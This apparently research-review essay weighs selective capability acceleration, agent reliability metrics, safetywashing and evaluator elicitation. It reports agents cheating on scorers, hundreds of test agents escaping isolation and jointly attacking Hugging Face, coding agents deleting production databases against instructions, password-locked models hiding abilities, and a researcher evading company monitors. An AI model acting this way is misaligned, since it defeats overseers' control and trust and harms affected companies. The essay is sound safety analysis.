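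Greenblatt and Stastny partly agree. They treat scheming as a separate problem, and expect it to account for most of the remaining risk if a careful developer has months of lead time. On the default path, they think slightly more of the risk comes from AIs that don't scheme but are insufficiently aligned, wise or competent. Better skills would therefore matter most at less careful developers, which may also be the least willing to train for them. They note that better alignment makes AIs more useful, so alignment work also has some spillover.

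Finally, a shorter timetable hurts projects that AI can't speed up much, such as campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment method and developing ways to verify computing agreements. Soares's argument about serial research applies here too. The critic isn't confident that selective acceleration does net harm, but considers its risks unnecessary when other projects look equally promising.

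### Which research AI will speed up first

Selective acceleration would be more urgent if AI helps capability research before it helps safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does. It scores five areas of capability research and five of safety research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, giving some weight to ratings by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and takes a weighted average. Higher scores mean that AI can speed up the work more easily.

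| Factor | Weight | Average for safety | Average for capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Not limited by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AIs | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
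| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Agent scaffolding, which includes much of the work on designed planning, scored highest of the ten areas, at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04.

The author spent about a week on the forecast and is uncertain about both the scores and the weights. In the table, capability research's advantage in feedback and its need for computing power nearly cancel out. Raising the weight on computing power from 2.5 to about 5.4 would eliminate the overall gap.

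A commenter disputed the scores for task length, arguing that once AIs can do week-long tasks, capability researchers will need weeks to test whether a new model is better, unless they find a quicker test. The commenter added that many safety researchers could still experiment on tasks that take minutes or hours. This may be true for some safety work, but an agent's most worrying behavior may appear only during long tasks.

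If the forecast is right, companies could respond without advancing any capability. For example, the author suggests that they give safety work a head start by using each new model only for safety research for its first month.

### A test of automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides experimental evidence that agents can do some safety research without special training for it. The study used Claude Opus 4.8 to improve the behavior of small open-weight models on ten problems that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to prompt injection.

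For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. After a monitor checked the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents shared their results and built on one another's methods. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data.

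The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that resists 60% of attacks before training and 80% afterwards has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged performance in math, general knowledge or following instructions.

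For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly every case, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience and had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, a selection that favors lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources.

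Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help either. Thirty runs that began this way did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the early version's score on this audit, which covered only the ten problems, so the result doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

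Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

Chen and colleagues didn't have their agents do capability research, so their experiment doesn't show whether safety or capability research gains more. Apart from the tests it optimizes, much of their setup could be used for either, and the code is public. The experiment weakens the case for advancing selected capabilities to work on safety problems that are already measurable, since a general-purpose model could do the work.

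### Work that nobody can score

Supporters of selective acceleration care most about research whose results are hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that such work is more common in alignment than in capability research. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, but alignment researchers have to judge how much to trust indirect evidence because they can't safely release a powerful AI to see whether it takes over.

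Combining that evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But suppose all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would miss the model if it were false. Then the chance that all ten miss the model is at least 5%. Agents that have the same training may be especially likely to make the same mistakes, and training them to satisfy human reviewers favors mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

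Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute conclude that agents need to get better at this kind of work. But developers can't reliably train them on human approval when human judgment of the work is flawed. Training on forecasting or other tasks with known answers might help, but without a way to judge the harder work, nobody would know whether the skill had transferred to it.

### Long-horizon planning

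Planning over months or years is among the hardest abilities to advance selectively. Greenblatt and Stastny expect deferral to require projects in which thousands or even hundreds of thousands of AI instances work together for months, perhaps at 50 times human speed. They still consider this ability a poor target for selective acceleration, because early progress would directly speed up capability research and because the ability strongly affects whether AIs could take over.

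They leave open that it may eventually be better for people to oversee the design of such large projects than to wait until highly intelligent AIs can quickly work it out themselves. But they expect that work to have more spillover than improving other safety-relevant skills.

A narrower kind of world modeling may be more promising. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict whether an alignment method will work before anyone runs the experiment. Its predictions would help agents decide which slow experiments to start and when to stop them. The approach would be fairly selective if the model learned only about alignment failures, but much less so if it learned to predict the results of training runs in general.

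### Measuring transfer

Researchers could test how much training a model on safety research also improves its general AI research. They would make three copies of an open-weight model, train one on safety research tasks and another on general AI research tasks with the same computing power, and leave the third unchanged. The safety tasks might include reducing deception in a small model and finding a planted error in an evaluation. The general tasks might include making training cheaper or raising math scores. All three would then attempt new tasks of both kinds, matched for length and difficulty.

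| Illustrative success rate | New safety tasks | New general AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 40% | 40% |
| Trained on safety research | 55% | 52% |
| Trained on general AI research | 50% | 56% |

One measure of transfer is the safety-trained model's gain on general tasks divided by its gain on safety tasks. Here the ratio is 12/15, or 0.8, so the training has improved research ability broadly. If the safety-trained model had reached only 43% on general tasks, the ratio would be 0.2, and selective acceleration would look much more feasible.

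To learn about planning in particular, researchers could repeat the comparison with tasks that take people an hour, a day and a week. They could also add long tasks unrelated to research, such as the database move. If transfer rises with task length, the model is probably learning to manage long projects of any kind.

For work that is hard to score, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training cutoff, so that people know the answers but the model doesn't. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest using unpublished conceptual research held by safety organizations. Experts could judge the models' answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

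Since the experiment might produce a better research agent, the researchers should keep the trained models private and decide beforehand at what level of transfer they would withhold the method. Finding little transfer in a small model would be only weak evidence about the systems that matter most. Greenblatt and Stastny think that by the time AIs are capable enough for deferral, training them in one area will very likely improve their performance in others substantially.

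## Whether making agents more reliable is safety work

Making agents more reliable helps prevent accidents, such as an agent deleting a database by mistake. But companies also need reliable agents before they can leave them to work alone, and a reliable agent can still pursue the wrong goal. Some parts of reliability have a better claim to being safety work than others.

### Four parts of reliability

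Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which failures can kill people. They divide an agent's reliability into four parts:

- Consistency: the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: the agent copes with small changes, such as a reworded instruction, a date in another format or a tool that briefly stops working.
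- Predictability: the agent can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: the agent's failures do limited damage. Rabanser and colleagues use the word only for operational harm, such as a wrong refund or a deleted file.

None of these is the same as accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes. Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 database moves, but one always completes the same 60 and the other has a 60% chance on every move. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's latest results, scores each task by

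consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. The agent with the fixed 60 scores 1 and the erratic one 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1.

Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it completes about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it completes than on those it fails. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but an administrator can't use its reports to decide which moves to stop.

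For safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the result is:

risk = (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the worst violation)

### How reliability changed as accuracy rose

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks involving web browsing and file handling, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. It ran every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. Another language model judged any damage the agents caused.

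This table compares the least and most accurate agents in Princeton's results. The last column, calculated from those results, gives each property's rank correlation with accuracy across all 15 agents. The correlation is 1 if the property and accuracy rank the agents in the same order, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Rank correlation with accuracy |
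|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Mildness of violations | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.39 |

The overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, was 0.69 for the least accurate agent and 0.85 for the most accurate. Rabanser and colleagues call the improvement over two years small. That judgment depends partly on the scale, since the gap to a perfect score shrank by about half. But the share of failed tasks fell more, by three quarters, and most of the gain in reliability came from predictability.

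Some of that gain may follow automatically from accuracy. An agent that always reports 90% confidence is badly calibrated if it completes 20% of its tasks and fairly well calibrated if it completes 85%, even though in neither case does its confidence indicate which tasks it will complete. Discrimination doesn't improve automatically with accuracy, and the most accurate agent was barely better than chance at it.

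Consistency improved little. On repeated runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different sequence. The sequence matters in a database move, for example, if the agent sometimes copies the records before it halts new orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

These results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and 15 agents are too few for precise correlations. The correlation of 0.42 for discrimination has a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.8.

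### From 99% to 99.9% per step

Small gains in reliability matter a great deal on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is

P = pⁿ

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes 100 steps 37% of the time, but raising its per-step success rate to 99.9% increases that to 90%. The number of steps it can complete half the time rises from 69 to 693, so a tenfold cut in errors lets it complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Its time horizon would rise about as much.

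In an article, TinyFish accepts this arithmetic as a rough guide but points out that nobody has measured a single success rate that applies to every step. Checking a file name is easier than choosing when to switch servers, and a mistake in the switch does more harm. Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine errors in ten, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step. Planning that includes checks can therefore improve reliability as much as making fewer mistakes.

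Greater reliability prevents accidents, but it also changes how companies use agents. Suppose a company tries 100 database moves a year with the 99% agent, and about 63 fail. With the 99.9% agent, only about 10 in 100 fail, so the company hands over 1,000 moves a year and stops watching most of them. About 95 now fail, roughly 50% more than before, and people are less likely to notice the failures.

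In *New Paper*, a blog post about their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that unreliability is one reason agents have had only gradual economic effects. They want success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before people stop worrying about reliability when agents do high-stakes work unsupervised. They expect each additional nine to be about as hard to reach as the one before. In the study itself, they defend reliability testing partly as a basis for "accelerating model development". A safety funder who pays for reliability work should therefore expect agents to become more useful and more widely used.

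### The "Safetywashing" test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, propose a way to check whether a supposed safety property is mostly general capability under another name. They built a general capability score in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and arranged them in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
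2. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate because of its units.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most.

If v is the list of weights, the models' capability scores are

c = Bv

This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. Ren and colleagues calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

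Several well-known safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Capability had a correlation of 0.81 with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 with scores on a test of everyday moral knowledge. More capable models tended to be less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. They were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so scores for avoiding this had a correlation of −0.67 with capability.

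For calibration, the result depended on the measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probability and what happened, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.96. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Brier score in two:

Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

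Here c is the model's stated confidence, and a(c) is how often it is right when it states that confidence. The first term measures calibration. The second shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, even if its calibration stays the same. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that always states 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24. If it becomes accurate enough to always state 90% confidence and remains perfectly calibrated, its score falls to 0.09 (lower is better).

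The same problem affects the reliability results. In Princeton's table, each agent's predictability score equals its Brier score, so predictability, the part of overall reliability that improved most, is partly a measure of accuracy.

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured general capability. A company can therefore present a larger model as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They want people who create new safety benchmarks to report how closely scores correlate with capability, and they advise safety researchers to focus on problems that larger models won't solve.

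### What a correlation leaves open

A safety gain still has value if more capable models also tend to have it. If accurate agents destroy fewer databases, fewer customers lose their records. A high correlation between the gain and capability is mainly evidence that companies will produce the gain anyway. In the risk calculation for a planning project, a high correlation lowers k_s, the share of the safety gain that wouldn't happen without the project, but not S, the gain itself. Getting the gain a year early could still matter if companies put agents in charge of power grids during that year.

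A correlation across models also can't show what a particular method does to one model. More capable agents may test backups more often, but a researcher could teach a weak agent to test them without improving anything else. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be a fair way to compare calibration methods on the same model. But they don't want the field to depend on researchers keeping the model the same, because researchers have dropped similar rules before when a benchmark became popular.

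Conversely, a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark useful, since noise alone can produce one. In the reliability study, the most accurate agents broke few rules, so their severity scores rest on few cases, which may partly explain the low correlation for severity. The 0.4 threshold is also imprecise, because with 26 models a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

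Rabanser and colleagues answer a related objection, that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable without special effort. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would be reliable, but current agents are far from perfect, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In their results, two agents completed 80% and 79% of their tasks, but the calculated risk from violations was more than ten times as high for the second.

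### Mistakes and wrong aims

Accidents are only some of the failures that worry safety researchers. An agent fails in competence when it tries to do what the user wants and gets it wrong, and it fails in aim when it pursues something the user doesn't want, however skillfully. One way to tell these failures apart is to ask whether the agent would have acted differently if it had correctly predicted the result.

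Fortune (2026) describes a failure of competence. Engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent couldn't tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud service and wrote that he had relied too much on the agent. A correct prediction of what the command would delete would probably have prevented the accident.

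The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, happened because agents pursued the wrong goal. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks their main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get credit for tasks they couldn't do. In their written reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined anyway.

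Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. They relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions without a note in the text. The counts are therefore approximate, but hundreds of agents almost certainly took part.

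These agents could plan well. One gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. More consistent agents with better plans would probably have carried out the attack more effectively. Rabanser and colleagues warn more generally that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

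The agents made one important mistake about their surroundings. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't built that check. Agents with a better world model might have submitted the answers and left Hugging Face alone, which would have left OpenAI with cheating that was harder to notice. Better prediction can change how an agent pursues a bad goal, but it doesn't correct the goal.

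### Which reliability work leans towards safety

Three kinds of reliability work do more for safety than raising the share of tasks an agent completes: getting agents to stop when they expect to fail, making their actions reversible, and limiting the damage they can do.

An agent's ability to stop at the right time depends on discrimination. Suppose 20 of 100 database moves would fail, and the company will let the agent stop and ask about 20. An agent that discriminates perfectly stops all 20 failures. An agent whose confidence predicts failure no better than chance stops about four, and interrupts 16 moves that would have succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models were close to chance on the customer-service tasks, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Most models did somewhat better on the general-assistant tasks.

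A project on getting agents to stop has to change what they do as well as what they know. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident recognized that their tasks were impossible, but looked for ways to cheat instead of reporting the problem. The work also improves capabilities somewhat, because an agent that can tell which attempts will fail can retry them, and developers can use its confidence to choose training examples.

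Making an agent's mistakes reversible and limiting their damage often requires no change to the model. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the cloud provider let the same command also delete the backups, which led to a 30-hour outage. If the provider had kept deleted data for a week, or stored the backups where the agent's credentials didn't work, PocketOS could have restored its records much sooner, though neither measure would help an agent complete any task.

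Written instructions are a poor substitute for such limits. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. In July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. An enforced limit, such as software that runs only the steps of an approved, readable plan, works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

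Enforced limits also offer some protection against failures of aim, since they don't depend on the agent's goals. But a limit that prevents most accidents may not stop an agent that looks for a way around it. Suppose a permission system has a flaw that one in a million ordinary commands triggers. A company whose agents run 10,000 commands a month would expect an accident about every eight years, but agents that search for the flaw might find it in an afternoon. Rabanser and colleagues tested ordinary faults and variations, not deliberate attacks. A research group that wants to count its damage limits as protection against badly aimed agents should therefore also test them with agents told to get around them.

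Many projects make agents both better at completing tasks and less likely to cause severe failures. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing severe failure rates among agents that complete the same share of tasks. If a procedure cuts destructive errors from 2% of database moves to 0.5% while completion stays at 70%, it is mainly safety work. If it raises completion to 85% while destructive errors stay at 2%, the agent is more useful but just as likely to destroy a database on each move, and the company using it will probably give it more moves to do.

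## Building strong agents in order to test them

Testing whether a permission system can stop an agent that is trying to get around it requires an agent good enough to find a way if one exists. A weak test agent may fail to break into a database that a better agent built on the same model would break into within minutes. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means searching for the prompts, tools and scaffold that bring out the most a model can do. If they succeed, they may have built the most capable agent anyone has made from that model and documented how to build it.

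This dilemma would be milder if evaluators could estimate what a better agent would do without building it.

### Sorting an agent's failures

METR proposed a way to do this in its 2024 guidelines for elicitation. It wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, because a thief could retrain stolen weights, and users will try prompts that the evaluators never thought of. Evaluators first make sure that the model can follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. They run the agent on development tasks, read what went wrong and sort the failures:

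- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. For example, the model refuses on ethical grounds, waits for an answer from a user who doesn't exist, or runs into a bug in the scaffold.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses sight of its goal.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix on one task that may cause trouble on another. An agent that checks every step may use up its budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), but an agent that checks less may miss errors elsewhere.

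In the final test, evaluators fix any spurious failure and repeat the run, or count the run as a success. They try to eliminate real failures on the development tasks, but they count any in the final test as failures. They may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures.

Suppose evaluators are testing whether an agent can break into a database server on a closed test network, and will demand extra safeguards if it succeeds more than half the time. It succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts. Of the 60 failures, 25 are spurious, 12 are tradeoffs and 23 are real.

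| Treatment of the failures | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 40% |
| Fix and repeat the spurious failures | 53% |
| Fix and repeat the spurious failures and tradeoffs | 63% |
| Count the spurious failures and tradeoffs as successes | 77% |

In the middle rows, repeated runs are assumed to succeed as often as runs that never had the problem, or 40 out of 75 times in the second row and 40 out of 63 in the third. The last row is probably too high, since an agent that gets past one mistake may make another. But evaluators who looked only at the raw score would have decided that the model needed no extra safeguards.

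Most of these corrections have little capability spillover. Any developer would fix a scaffold bug, and counting a failed run as a success doesn't require a better agent. The spillover comes mainly from trying to eliminate real failures, which METR asks evaluators to do in good faith. Even if the evaluators don't succeed, they end up with a list of the agent's weaknesses, sorted by how easy they are to fix, that a developer could work through.

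METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the kinds of failure behave as it expected. An evaluator who wants to please a company could also label an awkward failure "real", so METR suggested that a third party review the transcripts.

Some models might hide an ability. METR suggested testing the elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to seem less capable until it receives a password. In later experiments on such models, further training recovered the hidden abilities better than prompting did. An evaluator who has an excellent scaffold but isn't allowed to retrain the model could therefore still miss a hidden ability.

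### How much a better agent adds

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues measured many such improvements on one scale: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. An improvement that helps a model as much as training it with ten times the computing power has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 10. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, cites research that puts the gains from elicitation between 5 and 20.

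A year later, METR (2024) compared how much its own work and OpenAI's improved an agent's performance. On 195 tasks, an agent using the original GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30%. METR then added tools, rewrote prompts, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step and choose the one that a model trained on human ratings preferred. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase from 30% could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent much more capable once a developer has trained the model competently.

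Those models are obsolete, and scaffolds made a larger difference in a later comparison on programming tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds made by outside developers raised the success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% over the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop. The gap seems to be narrowing in more recent tests, though AISI can't tell whether scaffolds are becoming less important or the benchmark is becoming too easy.

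METR (2026) checked whether it was underestimating models by testing them in its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of the ones their developers sell. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Anthropic's Claude Code and METR's ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in both OpenAI's Codex and METR's Triframe scaffold, in which copies of the model advise on strategy, propose actions and rate them. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%, so neither product was clearly better than METR's scaffold. Claude Code and Codex are mostly meant for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

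The scaffold can still matter a great deal on other kinds of task. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that require web browsing and file reading, comparing ReAct with a scaffold that writes a plan before acting and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold, but among Anthropic's models, Opus gained the most from planning on these questions.

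The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct agent also had somewhat different tools, so planning may not explain the whole gap.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed public results for 18 models on several agent benchmarks. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold designed for the benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. The same scaffold could help one model and hurt another. Some of these scaffolds may fit their benchmark too closely to work well elsewhere.

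### Scaffolds for models trained end to end

Scaffolds will probably matter less once developers train models to plan for themselves. METR's comparison fits this, since a simple loop did about as well as a commercial product on its tasks. Starace's result doesn't refute it, because he turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money. His planning scaffolds may have replaced some of the thinking the models would otherwise have done.

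But end-to-end training can tie a model to a particular scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other, which outsiders couldn't easily copy. They can't show that this has happened, although Claude Code did exceptionally well on one of their benchmarks. If this kind of training becomes common, evaluators will need access to the developer's own scaffold.

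For now, evaluators can get much of the benefit without inventing new methods. The scaffolds in these comparisons already existed, so evaluators can try several on development tasks and use the best one in the final test. A larger token budget also helps. For about 8% of its cyber tasks, AISI found that agents succeeded only when it raised their budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Publishing that result shows others that a larger budget is worth paying for, but doesn't give them a new planning method.

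### What evaluators disclose

ARC Evals, the team that became METR, was at first cautious about what it published. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it left out the transcripts, the details of its agents and any close discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. It reported how many agents completed each task, which made it harder to compare models and so gave companies less reason to compete for the best score. By default, it kept new techniques private, and it planned an oversight board of people less invested in the project.

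Christiano, who had helped start the project, thought it should eventually share much more, including small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the test results. He argued that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that governments act on abilities they can see. People who build agents already know roughly what those agents can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

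His argument supports publishing results more strongly than it supports releasing working agents. A transcript of an agent breaking into a server may alarm a legislator, but the agent's code is useful mainly to people who build agents. Another participant in these debates therefore advised releasing the tests and keeping the best agent private. Companies could still test their models, and researchers could work on agents that refuse dangerous actions. But someone who runs the tests with a poor scaffold will get a low score and may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

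METR and AISI now publish a good deal of data and software. METR releases its analysis code and raw data on time horizons. Its *Featured Research* page also lists MALT, a dataset of agent behavior that undermines tests, such as cheating or deliberately doing badly, and Hawk, free software for running evaluations at scale. Hawk is built on AISI's Inspect, which is also open source and which Starace used for his experiment. A companion package to Inspect includes a working ReAct agent. Since ReAct has been public since 2022, releasing this agent adds little to what agent developers already have.

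AISI has also published its elicitation checklist, but it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. It has encouraged outsiders to build stronger agents. In *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*, Wang, Arbeid and colleagues offered rewards for scaffolds that would help AISI assess dangerous abilities.

### Simple agents with a safety margin

The easiest way to avoid building a strong agent is to test a simple one and add a margin for how much better a strong one could do. Suppose a simple agent succeeds on 35% of dangerous tasks, and evaluators require safeguards above 50%. The estimate is 43% if they add 8 percentage points, the gain METR measured in 2024, but 63% if they add the 28 points Starace found for Opus 4.7, so the choice of margin determines whether the model needs safeguards.

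Evaluators who choose this approach have to use a margin from someone who did the elicitation, usually on different tasks and an older model. They miss a danger if the margin is too small and raise false alarms if it is too large, in which case companies may stop listening to them.

The margin also has to cover improvements that developers make before the next test. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it extrapolated the model's time horizon six months ahead using aggressive assumptions. METR judged the risk low but couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend.

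### Sharing results privately with developers

Evaluators can instead build a strong agent and show it only to the company that made the model. The company learns about the danger without criminals getting the agent. But a leading developer is the organization most able to turn a better scaffold into a better product, or to train its next model on the transcripts. Private sharing therefore does more to prevent misuse by outsiders than to slow the race between companies.

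It also makes the evaluator less independent. METR worked on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its account. The assessment relied partly on what OpenAI told METR about elicitation and the model's training. Readers can't tell from the published version whether such an approval process removed anything important.

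### Testing inside companies

If the developer already has the strongest agents, evaluators can test those. METR did this for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies use them. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

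METR studied whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. The agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

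In one part of the project, METR used a person instead of a strong agent. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. Using a person tests safeguards against more skill than current agents have, without requiring a better agent, but a person can't imitate thousands of agents working at once.

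Testing inside companies adds little to what the developers can already do, and it can find dangers before a model's public release. Its main drawback is dependence on the companies, which decide whom to admit and can withdraw access later. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts access and free use of models. Outsiders can't repeat tests on internal models, and visiting evaluators may leak secrets or take up staff time.

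Four companies' cooperation is also weak evidence about agents that people build from downloadable models. Evaluators can test these without permission, as METR did with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, but they have to do the elicitation themselves.

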